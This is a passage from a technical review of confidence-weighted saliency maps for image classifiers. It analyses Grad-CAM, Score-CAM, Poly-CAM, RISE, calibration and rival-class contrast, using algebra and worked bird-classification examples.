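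Like GALORE's confidence maps, these maps only spread a whole-image result across the image. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest dividing an image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each separately.

### How well the scores spot errors

Recent work gives little reason to replace the largest softmax probability for ranking whole images by risk of error. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten everyday classes, and tested several scores on 10,000 images, 708 of which the network misclassified. The probability that a randomly chosen error looks less reliable than a randomly chosen correct prediction was 0.9230 for the largest softmax probability and 0.9233 for entropy, on which the certainty score depends. The distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class did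 worse, at 0.8224, and adding it to the other two scores lowered the result to 0.8814.

Gogulapati used one training run and one set of classes that are quite different from one another, so the near tie between the first two scores may not hold for 200 classes of similar birds. The broader finding has more support. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) studies scores that compare predictions across altered copies of an image. It reviews earlier evaluations and concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely beat scores from a single run of the classifier. It also cites a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every setting.

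As Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, the largest softmax probability compresses all of a network's features into one number. To a first approximation, the score in a vision network with 768 features responds to small feature changes along only one direction and not along the other 767. Gradient-based confidence maps use this first-order response, so they miss the same changes. This is not a reason to prefer the certainty or easiness score, because the gradient of any single number has only one direction, though that direction differs between scores.

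Shin and Kim address this by combining the largest softmax probability with a second signal. They remove the main directions of variation from an image's features and measure how far the remainder lies from that of correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The combined score ranked errors at least as well as the softmax probability alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and altered or unusual images. The gains were largest for networks whose softmax probability was a weak guide to errors. This supports the general idea behind the easiness score that information outside the class probabilities can help, though neither result shows whether the corresponding map would be class-specific.

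### What recalibration would do to a confidence map

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Modern networks tend to be overconfident. The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

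A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) notes, this never changes the predicted class. With $T = 2$, the probabilities 0.76, 0.20, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.55, 0.28, 0.11 and 0.06, and the certainty score falls from 0.51 to 0.21.

The effect on a confidence map is less obvious, because min-max normalisation discards the overall level. With gradient times activation and only two classes, the temperature multiplies all derivatives of the score by the same factor, so the normalised map stays the same. With more classes, the map can change, because each other class contributes to the gradient of the largest probability in proportion to its own probability. In the example, recalibration reduces the tanager's share of the other classes' total probability from 83% to 62%, which would shift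 the map away from what separates a cardinal from a tanager and towards what separates it from less likely birds. The probabilities could then be better calibrated, but the map less useful for comparing the cardinal with the tanager, which is the most important comparison.

Experiments so far have measured the effect on other kinds of map. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) reports that calibration made the maps of one perturbation method, which explains a prediction by altering the image, smoother and more faithful in a test that deletes pixels. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adjusts the temperature according to how much of the image is hidden, since a classifier can be well calibrated on whole photographs but not on partly hidden ones. Integrated gradients might face a similar problem, because it evaluates the network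 on weakened activations that no normal photograph produces.

Temperature scaling the classifier does not change a finished easiness score, because a separate network produces that score. Developers would have to check that network's calibration on its own.

### Ordinary gradients applied to uncertainty

Even a good score is of little use if the attribution function can't produce a sensible map of it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* that ordinary gradient maps are unreliable for explaining uncertainty. Uncertainty values are often very small, so their gradients can almost vanish during backpropagation to the pixels, leaving only scattered dots on the map. Many methods also produce values that don't add up to the uncertainty they are meant to explain.

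Their remedy, UA-Backprop, avoids taking the gradient of the uncertainty directly. It first splits the uncertainty into one share per class. For the entropy of a single network, the share of class $c$ is $-p_c\log p_c$. In the four-class example, the tanager has the largest share, 0.32 of the total of 0.68, although its probability is only 0.20. The method then passes these shares back to the logits, using softmax derivatives that it rescales so that none becomes tiny and nothing is lost. Finally it computes an attribution map $M_c$ for each logit, with positive values that add up to one, and combines them:

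$$M(x) = \sum_c U_c\, M_c(x)$$

Here $U_c$ is the share of uncertainty that reached the logit of class $c$. The values of $M$ therefore add up to the total uncertainty. Wang and colleagues average the maps over an ensemble of networks, which lets them explain the networks' disagreement as well as the entropy.

The maps were tested by blurring the pixels with the highest values and measuring how much of the disagreement disappeared. With blurring limited to 2% or 5% of the pixels, the largest reduction, averaged over four datasets and both limits, was 61% for UA-Backprop, 57% for FullGrad and 54% for plain gradients. A variant of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image averaged 58% and beat UA-Backprop on two of the datasets. Plain gradients are therefore worse on average but still useful.

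The objection also applies only partly to GALORE. Its maps are computed on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer, so gradients pass through fewer layers and have less chance to fade. Normalisation also restores the scale of gradients that are weak but orderly. However, it would amplify noise too, so the objection still applies to images on which the classifier is almost certain.

UA-Backprop would not be a simple replacement in any case, because its values are all positive and so don't show whether a region raises or lowers the uncertainty. A cardinal's head, for example, contributes to the Cardinal logit, so it adds to the uncertainty map even when it is the feature that resolves the doubt. Inverting that map to show confidence would dim the head along with the body. The ordinary gradient of a confidence score keeps the sign that distinguishes them.

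## What the mathematics says the multiplication can change

Algebra can partly settle whether multiplying a class map by a confidence map makes it more class-specific. With some confidence scores, the product map ranks the places in a photograph in the same order as the plain map, while other scores add a comparison with rival classes that the plain map may lack. The result depends on the score, the attribution function, and whether the class map explains a logit or a probability.

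### Scaling and reordering

Multiplying a whole map by the confidence score leaves the ranking of its locations unchanged because, for values $a_i$ and $a_j$ at two locations and any positive number $\lambda$, $\lambda a_i > \lambda a_j$ exactly when $a_i > a_j$. Min-max normalisation then cancels the number:

$$\frac{\lambda a_i - \lambda a_{\min}}{\lambda a_{\max} - \lambda a_{\min}} = \frac{a_i - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

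Multiplying by the confidence score can still change the highlighted region if software applies one threshold to many images without normalising again. With a score of 0.76 and a threshold of 0.5, a location with a value of 0.6 drops out of the region, because 0.6 × 0.76 is about 0.46.

The same cancellation affects confidence maps. Gradient times activation and Grad-CAM both scale with the gradient. If one output's gradient is a positive multiple of another's, their raw maps differ by that factor and their normalised maps are identical, even if the two outputs measure different things.

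A confidence map with its own pattern can reorder locations, but only within limits. Suppose the class map is brighter at location $i$ than at location $j$, and let $b_i$ and $b_j$ be the values of the confidence map there. If all four values are positive, $j$ is brighter in the product only when

$$\frac{b_j}{b_i} > \frac{a_i}{a_j}$$

The product reverses the class map's order and ranks $j$ above $i$ only if the ratio of $j$ to $i$ in the confidence map is larger than the ratio of $i$ to $j$ in the class map. If the body is twice as bright as the head in the class map, the head must be more than twice as bright as the body in the confidence map to be brighter in the product. If the order is the same in both maps, it is the same in the product.

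### The largest softmax probability

The predicted class $y^*$ is the class with the largest probability, so the simplest confidence score is that class's own probability:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(x) = \max_y h_y(x) = h_{y^*}(x)$$

Unless two classes tie for first place, the two sides also stay equal when the activations change slightly. Their gradients are therefore the same. If the class map explains the probability too, the two maps are identical and the product is a square:

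$$A(x,y^*) = a(h_{y^*}(x)) \cdot a(s_{\text{soft}}(x)) = a(h_{y^*}(x))^2$$

Squaring turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, so the map has more contrast and looks sharper. But it still ranks the locations in the same order, because normalised values are never negative.

Wang and Vasconcelos evaluate heatmaps on bird photographs with precision-recall curves, which they trace by varying the threshold above which a region counts as highlighted. Precision is the share of annotated parts in the highlighted region that distinguish the class, and recall is the share of all distinguishing parts that fall in that region. In every image, a threshold of $T$ on the plain map selects the same region as a threshold of $T^2$ on its square. The two curves must therefore coincide, which can be tested. A measure that uses one fixed threshold can change, because a threshold of 0.5 on the squared map corresponds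 to about 0.71 on the plain map.

As a small exception, pixels can change rank if software multiplies the maps on the coarse grid before stretching the result over the photograph. A pixel halfway between grid values of 1 and 0 gets 0.5 in both the plain map and the squared one. A pixel surrounded by values of 0.6 gets 0.6 in the plain map but 0.36 in the squared one, so the order of the two pixels reverses. Such differences come from interpolation and don't reflect confidence.

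In GALORE, Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that confidence scores help with every kind of explanation they test. When the product map uses the largest softmax probability as its confidence score, a gain in the precision-recall curve beyond interpolation effects would mean that they computed the maps differently from how their formulas describe, for example from logits.

### The certainty score with two classes

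The certainty score contains the probabilities of all classes, so its map might be expected to add more. Differentiating its formula gives

$$\nabla s_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{\log C}\sum_y (\log h_y + 1)\,\nabla h_y = \frac{1}{\log C}\sum_y \log h_y\,\nabla h_y$$

The 1 disappears because the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. With two classes, a rise in one probability is an equal fall in the other, which means that $\nabla h_2 = -\nabla h_1$. The formula then becomes

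$$\nabla s_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\log\frac{h_1}{h_2}\;\nabla h_1$$

If the classifier predicts class 1, $h_1$ is larger than $h_2$, so the factor in front of $\nabla h_1$ is positive (1.66 for probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24). Normalisation removes this factor, so the product is again the square of the class map. In a two-class problem, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, neither score computed from the classifier's own probabilities can change the ranking.

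The discriminant map from SCOUT reduces in a similar way. With two classes and gradient times activation, the rival's normalised map is one minus the class map, so its complement is the class map. The confidence map also equals the class map, so the product of the three is the class map cubed. With more classes, the rival's map contains new information, but if the score is the largest softmax probability, the confidence map only makes the class map count twice.

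The deliberative map uses the map of $1-s$. When $s$ is the largest softmax probability and the attribution method is gradient times activation, this is one minus the map of the predicted class. If the predicted class is one of the two candidates, the formula then contains the factor $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the value of that class's map. This factor is zero where the evidence for the prediction is strongest and largest where the evidence is moderate. Wang and Vasconcelos found that only the easiness score improved deliberative maps, and they suggest that scores computed from the classifier's own outputs are not always reliable measures of difficulty. The softmax score may also have failed to help because its difficulty map is only an inverted class map.

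### How a comparison with rivals enters

The picture changes when the class map explains a logit and the confidence map explains a probability. For any number of classes, the gradient of the softmax probability of class $c$ is

$$\nabla h_c = h_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k h_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the sum includes $c$. Taking the term for $c$ out of the sum makes the comparison easier to see:

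$$\nabla h_c = h_c(1-h_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c}\alpha_k \nabla z_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{h_k}{1-h_c}$$

Each weight $\alpha_k$ is a rival's share of the probability left over by class $c$, so the weights add up to one. In the four-bird example with a Cardinal probability of 0.76, the tanager's weight is 0.83. Up to a positive factor, the gradient-times-activation map of the Cardinal probability is therefore the Cardinal logit map minus a weighted average of the rivals' logit maps, with most of the weight on the tanager's map.

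The largest softmax probability depends on the differences between class logits. Multiplying a class's logit map by a confidence map of this probability can therefore dim features that the leading classes share, even if the user has not named a rival class. However, the useful information comes from the confidence map, so a developer could show that map alone instead of multiplying it by a logit map that is bright on the shared features.

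The certainty score compares the classes differently. Substituting the softmax gradient into its formula gives

$$\nabla s_{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{\log C}\sum_y h_y\,(\log h_y + H)\,\nabla z_y$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities. Evidence for class $y$ raises the certainty if $h_y$ is larger than $e^{-H}$ and lowers it if $h_y$ is smaller. More than one class can be above that limit. Suppose a classifier for 200 birds gives 0.45 each to Cardinal and Summer Tanager, with Cardinal marginally ahead, and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 198. The entropy is then 1.48 and the limit is 0.23, so evidence for either of the two birds raises the certainty.

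In that case, a feature that adds one unit to both leading logits is twice as bright in the certainty map as a feature that adds one unit to the Cardinal logit alone. In the map of the Cardinal probability, the shared feature is only 18% as bright as the distinctive one. With more than two classes, then, the certainty map can differ from the class map, but it may do so by emphasising features that the closest rival classes share.

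### A worked example

A three-class example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a photograph has a head, a body and a background, and each logit is the sum of the three regions' contributions. The head adds 1 to the logit of class 1 only, the body adds 2 to the logits of classes 1 and 2, and the background adds nothing. The logits are then 3, 2 and 0, and the softmax probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The classifier predicts class 1, with class 2 second, and the difference between their logits comes entirely from the head.

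In the map of the class 1 logit, the head has a raw value of 1 and the body 2, or 0.5 and 1 after normalisation. For the map of the class 1 probability, the softmax gradient gives

$$\text{head: } 0.705 \times (1 - 0.705) = 0.208, \qquad \text{body: } 0.705 \times \big(2 - 2(0.705 + 0.260)\big) = 0.050$$

The normalised values are 1 and 0.24. The certainty score has an entropy of 0.714. Its formula gives raw values of 0.234 for the head and 0.168 for the body, which normalise to 1 and 0.72. The background is 0 in every map.

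| Map | Head | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 logit | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Class 1 probability | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Certainty score | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Logit × probability | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Logit × certainty | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Probability × probability | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Probability × certainty | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The logit map is twice as high on the body as on the head. Multiplying it by the probability map makes the head brighter than the body, but multiplying it by the certainty map leaves the body brighter, because the certainty map is only 1.39 times as high on the head as on the body.

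The two confidence maps differ because they give the rival classes different weights. In the probability map, class 2 has 88% of the rivals' total weight, so the body's evidence for class 1 nearly cancels out. In the certainty map, class 2 has 64% and class 3, which the classifier has almost ruled out, has 36%. The body stays bright there because it separates class 1 from class 3.

The probability map favours the head by about 4 to 1, while the product of logit and probability favours it by only about 2 to 1. For finding what separates the leading classes, the plain probability map does better here. Squaring the probability map raises its ratio to about 18 to 1, which looks far more convincing but rests on the same evidence.

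The rows of the table that describe the published maps depend on whether Wang and Vasconcelos computed the class map from probabilities or logits. Their formulas use the probability, and *Deliberative Explanations* states that class attributions start from the softmax output. The code behind the experiments may not follow the formulas, however. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM on the logit, so software that combines existing tools could easily have used logits for the class map.

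### Methods that subtract the rivals directly

Several researchers have used the same comparison without any confidence map. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposes subtracting the rivals' maps with the weights $\alpha_k$. It shows that for most gradient-based methods the result equals a map of the probability, so a program can compute it just by starting backpropagation after the softmax instead of before it.

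In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the work and extended the proof to XGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to derivatives where a channel is active. The proof works only for maps that add and subtract like the gradients, so they had to drop the step that sets negative values to zero.

They also confirmed that explaining a logit is different from explaining a probability. They tested nine trained networks by changing each input pixel very slightly in the direction of a gradient map. Following the logit's gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the network's accuracy.

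For CUB200 photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, the ordinary logit maps of the top two classes differed mostly in strength, while the weighted maps were almost complementary. This is expected from the algebra, because when two classes hold nearly all the probability, anything that raises one class's probability lowers the other's.

Other methods choose different weights for the rivals. Mean contrast subtracts the average of the other classes' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest rival. In the worked example, the normalised values are:

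| What is subtracted from the class 1 logit map | Head | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average of the other two maps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Map of the strongest rival | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Maps weighted by probability | 1.00 | 0.24 |

An average gives the closest rival the same weight as an irrelevant class, which is only 1/199 when there are 200 classes. Eriksson and colleagues found that mean contrast and the unmodified map look extremely similar. Max contrast removes the body completely but ignores every class except one.

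The softmax gradient also works with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which doesn't rely on the ordinary gradient. LRP starts with the logit of one class and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the units in proportion to their contributions. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) illustrates a weakness of LRP with a small network in which one unit contributes strongly to two classes. LRP gives that unit the most relevance, although a different unit distinguishes the two classes.

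An earlier remedy, contrastive LRP, starts with the logit at the predicted class and an equal negative share of it at each other class. For the logits 3, 2 and 0, the starting values are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. Iwana and colleagues instead start with the softmax derivatives, 0.208, −0.183 and −0.025, so the second most probable class gets a much larger negative value than the class with a probability near zero. They found that this worked better than equal penalties for a water ouzel, one of about 60 birds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

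In one of Iwana and colleagues' examples, a picture of a spider's web, the method removed the spider almost entirely. This makes the map more specific to "spider web", but the spider may well have helped the network recognise the web. The method also did poorly when the object filled the whole picture or was only a minor part of it, which they attribute to other classes overwhelming the target. The starting values add up to zero, so little relevance remains if the target and the other classes depend on the same pixels. Close-up photographs of birds may have the same problem.

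### Changes that affect the map but not the prediction

A logit map has a further weakness because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, consider a network that averages each channel over the grid and then computes the logits in one final layer. Adding a number $\delta$ to the weight of channel $i$ for every class changes all logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But the map of each class changes by $\delta$ times the activation of that channel at every location. A large negative $\delta$ can turn evidence for a class into apparent evidence against it.

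Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, state the problem more generally. If the values in a network's gradient-times-activation map add up to the logit, adding any one pattern to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two networks could therefore give the same probabilities for a photograph but have completely different logit maps.

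The worked example shows what this does to a product map. Lowering the body's contribution to all three logits by 2 changes them to 1, 0 and −2, and the probabilities stay the same. The confidence maps don't change either, because the weights in both gradients add up to zero, so whatever the classes share cancels out. The logit map does change:

| Contribution of the head and body to the logits | Logit map: head, body | Logit × certainty: head, body |
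|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.72 |
| Average over the three classes subtracted | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.72 |
| Body lowered by 2 for every class | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The product is larger for the body in the first row and for the head in the other two, although the probabilities and the certainty map are the same in all three. Multiplying a logit map by a confidence map doesn't remove the arbitrary part of the logit map. If the class map explains the probability instead, neither factor has an arbitrary part.

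Setpal and Liu's solution is to subtract the logit maps of two classes, which removes any shared pattern. They call the result a ContrastiveCAM. Let $S_{ck}$ be the sum of the values in the map of class $c$ minus the map of class $k$. The probability of class $c$ then follows exactly:

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-S_{ck}}}$$

In the example, the sums are 0 for class 1 with itself, 1 with class 2 and 3 with class 3. The formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-3}) = 0.705$, which matches the softmax. No single logit map can provide this probability, because one logit alone doesn't determine it.

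But with 200 classes, each prediction has 199 such comparisons. Setpal and Liu also define a single combined map, which subtracts the average map of all classes. This is mean contrast, up to a constant factor, and it makes the head and the body equally bright in the example. So removing the arbitrary pattern does not by itself isolate what separates a class from its closest rival.

Ordinary training probably keeps the problem smaller than the theorem allows. For each training image, the usual cross-entropy loss changes each class's final-layer weights by amounts that sum to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent does not change their average. With many classes, random starting weights average close to zero, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the average further. When the average is zero, the logit map and the mean-contrast map are identical. Eriksson and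 colleagues trained with weight decay, which may be why they could hardly tell the two maps apart. The second row of the table is then the most realistic of the three, and in that row the certainty map does help the head.

Oh and Noh take a different route. They keep the trained classifier for its predictions but add a second output layer, in which each class has its own sigmoid, a function that turns one logit into a number between 0 and 1 without looking at the others. Training each sigmoid to answer yes or no for its class removes the freedom to shift all logits together. It also removes the difference between explaining a logit and explaining a probability, because the sigmoid's gradient is

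$$\nabla \sigma(z_c) = \sigma(z_c)\,(1-\sigma(z_c))\,\nabla z_c$$

This is always a positive multiple of the logit's gradient. If the confidence score were the largest sigmoid output, gradient times activation or Grad-CAM would therefore produce a squared class map from either quantity. Any comparison with rival classes would have to come from what the weights learned in training.

### Where the squaring stops

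The results for the two scores rely on the gradient at one point, so they may not hold for attribution functions that also evaluate the network elsewhere. Integrated gradients, for example, follows a path from the baseline to the actual activations, and another class may have the largest probability along part of it. The map of the largest softmax probability then uses that class's gradient on that part, and the product is no longer an exact square. The product is still an exact square if the predicted class has the largest probability along the whole path.

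For the certainty score with two classes, the factor in front of the gradient changes along the path, so integrated gradients can give different class and confidence maps. But if each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, the gradient changes only in length and sign, so the two maps are identical as long as both the probability and the certainty are higher at the end of the path than at the start.

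SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Score-CAM, which weights channels by the network's output on masked images, also evaluate altered inputs. For a small example like the one above, Shapley values are easy to work out by hand. They need the outputs for every combination of visible regions:

| Visible regions | Probability of class 1 | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.00 |
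| Head only | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Body only | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Each region's Shapley value is the average of how much the output rises when the region appears first and when it appears second. For the probability, the head gets 0.24 and the body 0.13, or 1 and 0.55 after normalisation. For the certainty score, the head gets 0.13 and the body 0.22, or 0.62 and 1. The body raises the certainty score more because it nearly rules out class 3, whose probability falls from 0.33 to 0.06 when the body appears first. Shapley values include the effect of that whole fall, whereas the gradient only measures the effect of slightly more evidence once class 3 is almost excluded.

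Multiplying the two maps gives 0.62 for the head and 0.55 for the body. The product separates the two regions less clearly than the class map alone, even though it is not a square. Weighting by the largest softmax probability would still give an exact square here, because class 1 has the highest probability in every row.

With the second-order attribution function in *Deliberative Explanations*, the effect of the multiplication depends on the confidence score. Wang and Vasconcelos add a term for the curvature of the output, which is how the gradient itself changes. The largest softmax probability and the probability of the predicted class have the same gradient and curvature, so the product of their maps is still a square. The certainty score has a different curvature even with two classes, so its map can differ from the class map.

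None of these identities applies to the easiness score, which comes from a separate network. Its confidence map can rank locations differently from any map of the classifier's outputs. For example, it can highlight a branch or a patch of sky if photographs with such backgrounds were easy to classify in training. The formula for the score does not subtract rival classes, so any preference for distinctive parts must be learned by the second network.

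## Confidence as a weight on channels, masks and image locations

Weighting an attribution map by a single confidence score does not change how its regions rank. Several methods instead measure confidence many times for one image, for example once per channel or once per patch, before they form the map. Different regions then get different scores, so confidence can affect which region is brightest. Most of these methods need extra forward passes (runs of the classifier from image to output).

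### Score-CAM

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which measures the effect of raising the channel's activations slightly. *Score-CAM*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, instead measures how the class score changes when the classifier is shown only the channel's region. In one example, the channel with the largest Grad-CAM weight (0.035) covered the head, but showing only that region raised the class score less than showing only the region of either of two channels with weights of 0.027 and 0.021.

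The program stretches each channel $A^k$ to the size of the image and applies min-max normalisation, which gives a mask $H^k$ with values from 0 to 1. It multiplies the image $X$ by the mask, so everything outside the channel's active region goes dark, and runs the classifier on the result. If $f_c$ is the output for class $c$ and $X_b$ is a black image, the weight of the channel and the final map are

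$$w_k = f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X_b), \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

where $\odot$ denotes multiplication pixel by pixel. The method needs one forward pass per channel, one to obtain the channels and one for the black image. That makes 514 passes for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, and 2,050 for ResNet-50, which has 2,048.

*Score-CAM* is ambiguous about the output $f_c$. In its main definitions, $f_c$ is the probability of the class, but its algorithm uses the logit, then applies a softmax across the channels so that their weights add up to one. This choice can change which region is brightest.

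Suppose a photograph has three channels, each with activation 1 on one region and 0 elsewhere. The regions are a bird's head, its body and a branch, which contribute to the logits like the head, body and background in the earlier three-class example. The head therefore supports only Cardinal, and the body supports Cardinal and Summer Tanager equally. The Cardinal probability is 0.58 with only the head visible, 0.47 with only the body and 0.33 with neither. The possible channel weights are:

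| Channel | Rise in logit | Softmax of the logit rises | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Body | 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With probabilities as weights, the head is almost twice as bright as the body, because the body alone gives two birds similar probabilities. The body is twice as bright as the head with logits, and applying a softmax across channels increases that ratio to 2.7. The softmax also gives some weight to the branch, which contributes nothing. Since a softmax never produces a negative weight, a channel that lowers the class score would also brighten the map.

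Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for the cat covered both animals when the weights were raw logits, but only the cat when they were softmax values.

Score-CAM measures confidence per channel, so a channel that responds to red feathers on both the head and the body has the same weight in both places. The method can therefore favour the head only if some channels respond mainly to the head.

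### Poly-CAM

Showing a region alone is only one way to test its importance. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, also hide the region and measure how far the class probability falls. They define three weights:

$$w_k^{+} = f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X_b)$$

$$w_k^{-} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_c(X) - f_c(X \odot (1-H^k))\big)$$

$$w_k^{\pm} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_c(X) + f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X \odot (1-H^k))\big)$$

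The first is Score-CAM's weight with the class probability as the output, the second measures the fall, and the third combines them. Englebert and colleagues set $f_c(X_b)$ to zero in their experiments instead of measuring it. This hardly matters with 1,000 classes, where chance is about 0.001, but in the three-class example it would give the useless branch a weight of 0.33.

The rise and the fall are almost equal in that example. Hiding the head lowers the Cardinal probability from 0.71 to 0.47, a fall of 0.24, and hiding the body lowers it to 0.58, a fall of 0.13. The rise and the fall differ more when cues overlap. If the head and the wing can each identify the bird, showing either one raises the probability a lot, but hiding either one barely lowers it while the other is visible. If the classifier needs both cues together, the rises are small and the falls are large.

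Background context behaves like the second case. Englebert and colleagues found that maps based on the fall highlighted context more often, because removing context hurts the prediction even though context means little on its own. In a picture of a barn, an ox and mountains, the fall-based map for "barn" included part of a mountain. The rise-based map was the most specific to each class.

When only two regions affect the output, as in the example, the average of a region's rise and fall equals its Shapley value. With more regions, the Shapley value also counts the cases in which the region appears after some regions and before others. Poly-CAM skips these cases.

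Poly-CAM's other contribution is a sharper map, which it builds from the last layer back to the early ones:

$$P_l = N\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_{l,k} A_l^k\Big)\Big) \odot U(P_{l+1})$$

Here $U$ stretches the coarser map $P_{l+1}$ to the finer grid of layer $l$, and $N$ divides each value by the average of its neighbourhood. Suppose one coarse position has a value of 0.8 and covers four finer positions with values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so the new values are 2.4, 0.8, 0 and 0, which still average 0.8. The early layer changes how importance is spread within a small area, but not which areas are important. The formula multiplies two maps location by location, as a product map does, but here the multiplication adds detail.

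The extra layers add a lot of computation. The five layers that Englebert and colleagues use in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total, so computing the rise or the fall alone requires 1,472 masked images, and computing the combined weight requires 2,944.

### Confidence-induced CAM

*A Novel Confidence Induced Class Activation Mapping for MRI Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Chen, Shi and Ho, 2023) adapts Score-CAM to outline tumours with a classifier that only learned whether a scan contains one. The method masks the scan with each channel as before. If the classifier is less confident of a tumour in the masked scan than in a blank image, the channel gets a weight of zero. Otherwise its weight is the confidence for the masked scan, divided by the sum of these confidences over all remaining channels.

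They illustrate the method with three masked images whose logits are 7.8, 10.0 and −1.6. A softmax across channels gives weights of about 0.1, 0.9 and 0, so the second channel dominates the map. A sigmoid turns the logits into confidences of more than 0.999 for the first two and 0.17 for the third. If a blank image scores above 0.17, the rule removes the third channel and the first two each get a weight of 0.5. Without the rule, the third would get a weight of 0.08.

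Equal weights suit Chen and colleagues, who want the map to cover the whole tumour. They are less useful for telling similar birds apart, because two channels that both make the classifier nearly certain get almost the same weight even when one supplies much stronger evidence. The cut-off also makes the weights jump. If a blank image scores 0.33, a channel whose masked image scores 0.34 gets a weight of 0.34 before the division, while a channel whose masked image scores 0.32 gets zero. Score-CAM uses the rise in confidence over the blank image, so it would give the first channel a weight of only 0.01.

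Chen and colleagues compute the map at the original image size and at double the size, then average the two. Their ResNet-18 has 512 channels in the last layer, so this takes 1,024 masked images, half of them with four times as many pixels. A separate algorithm then turns the averaged map into an outline.

### RISE

Channels are available only to someone who can look inside the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, need only its inputs and outputs. They hide random parts of the image many times and define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible:

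$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_c(X \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(X \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The right-hand side is a sum of $N$ random masks, each weighted in proportion to the classifier's confidence in the class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the two sides agree in expectation only for masks that show or hide each pixel completely. In practice, RISE's masks also have intermediate values.

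Those values come from how RISE makes its masks. It starts with a 7 × 7 grid and makes each cell visible with a probability of one half. It then stretches the grid smoothly until it is slightly larger than the image and crops it at a random position. Hiding single pixels independently would allow far more possible masks and could cause erratic changes in the output. Petsiuk and colleagues use 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask requires its own forward pass, and some of their maps still contain noise from the sampling.

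In the three-region example, the average Cardinal probability is 0.64 when the head is visible, 0.59 when the body is visible and 0.52 when the branch is visible. The branch contributes nothing, but its value is high because the head or body is often visible at the same time, so only the differences between values are informative. Min-max normalisation rescales the values to 1, 0.55 and 0, which are in the same proportions as the Shapley values of the Cardinal probability.

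### CALM and CAPE

All these methods test an existing classifier from outside the layers that make its decision. CALM, the model by Kim and colleagues that treats the place of the decisive cue as a hidden variable, has location shares built into the prediction:

$$p(y,z \mid x) = p(y \mid x,z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The first factor comes from a softmax over the classes at each location $z$. The second comes from another branch of the network, which produces a positive number for each location and divides it by the total. A single forward pass produces both the prediction and the map.

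A value of 0.2 in the map of a class means that the network assigns a probability of 0.2 to that class with its cue at that location. The factor $p(y \mid x,z)$ is closer to local confidence than GALORE's confidence map, which only divides up a score for the whole image. But this factor isn't strictly local, because each position in the last grid uses information from a large part of the image.

The cue's location isn't labelled, so training has to infer it. Kim and colleagues tried two methods. One maximises the probability of the correct class summed over all locations. The other is expectation-maximisation, which uses the network's current estimate of the location as the target for the next step. If the current map of the correct class has 0.54 on the head and 0.18 elsewhere, the target for the head is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75.

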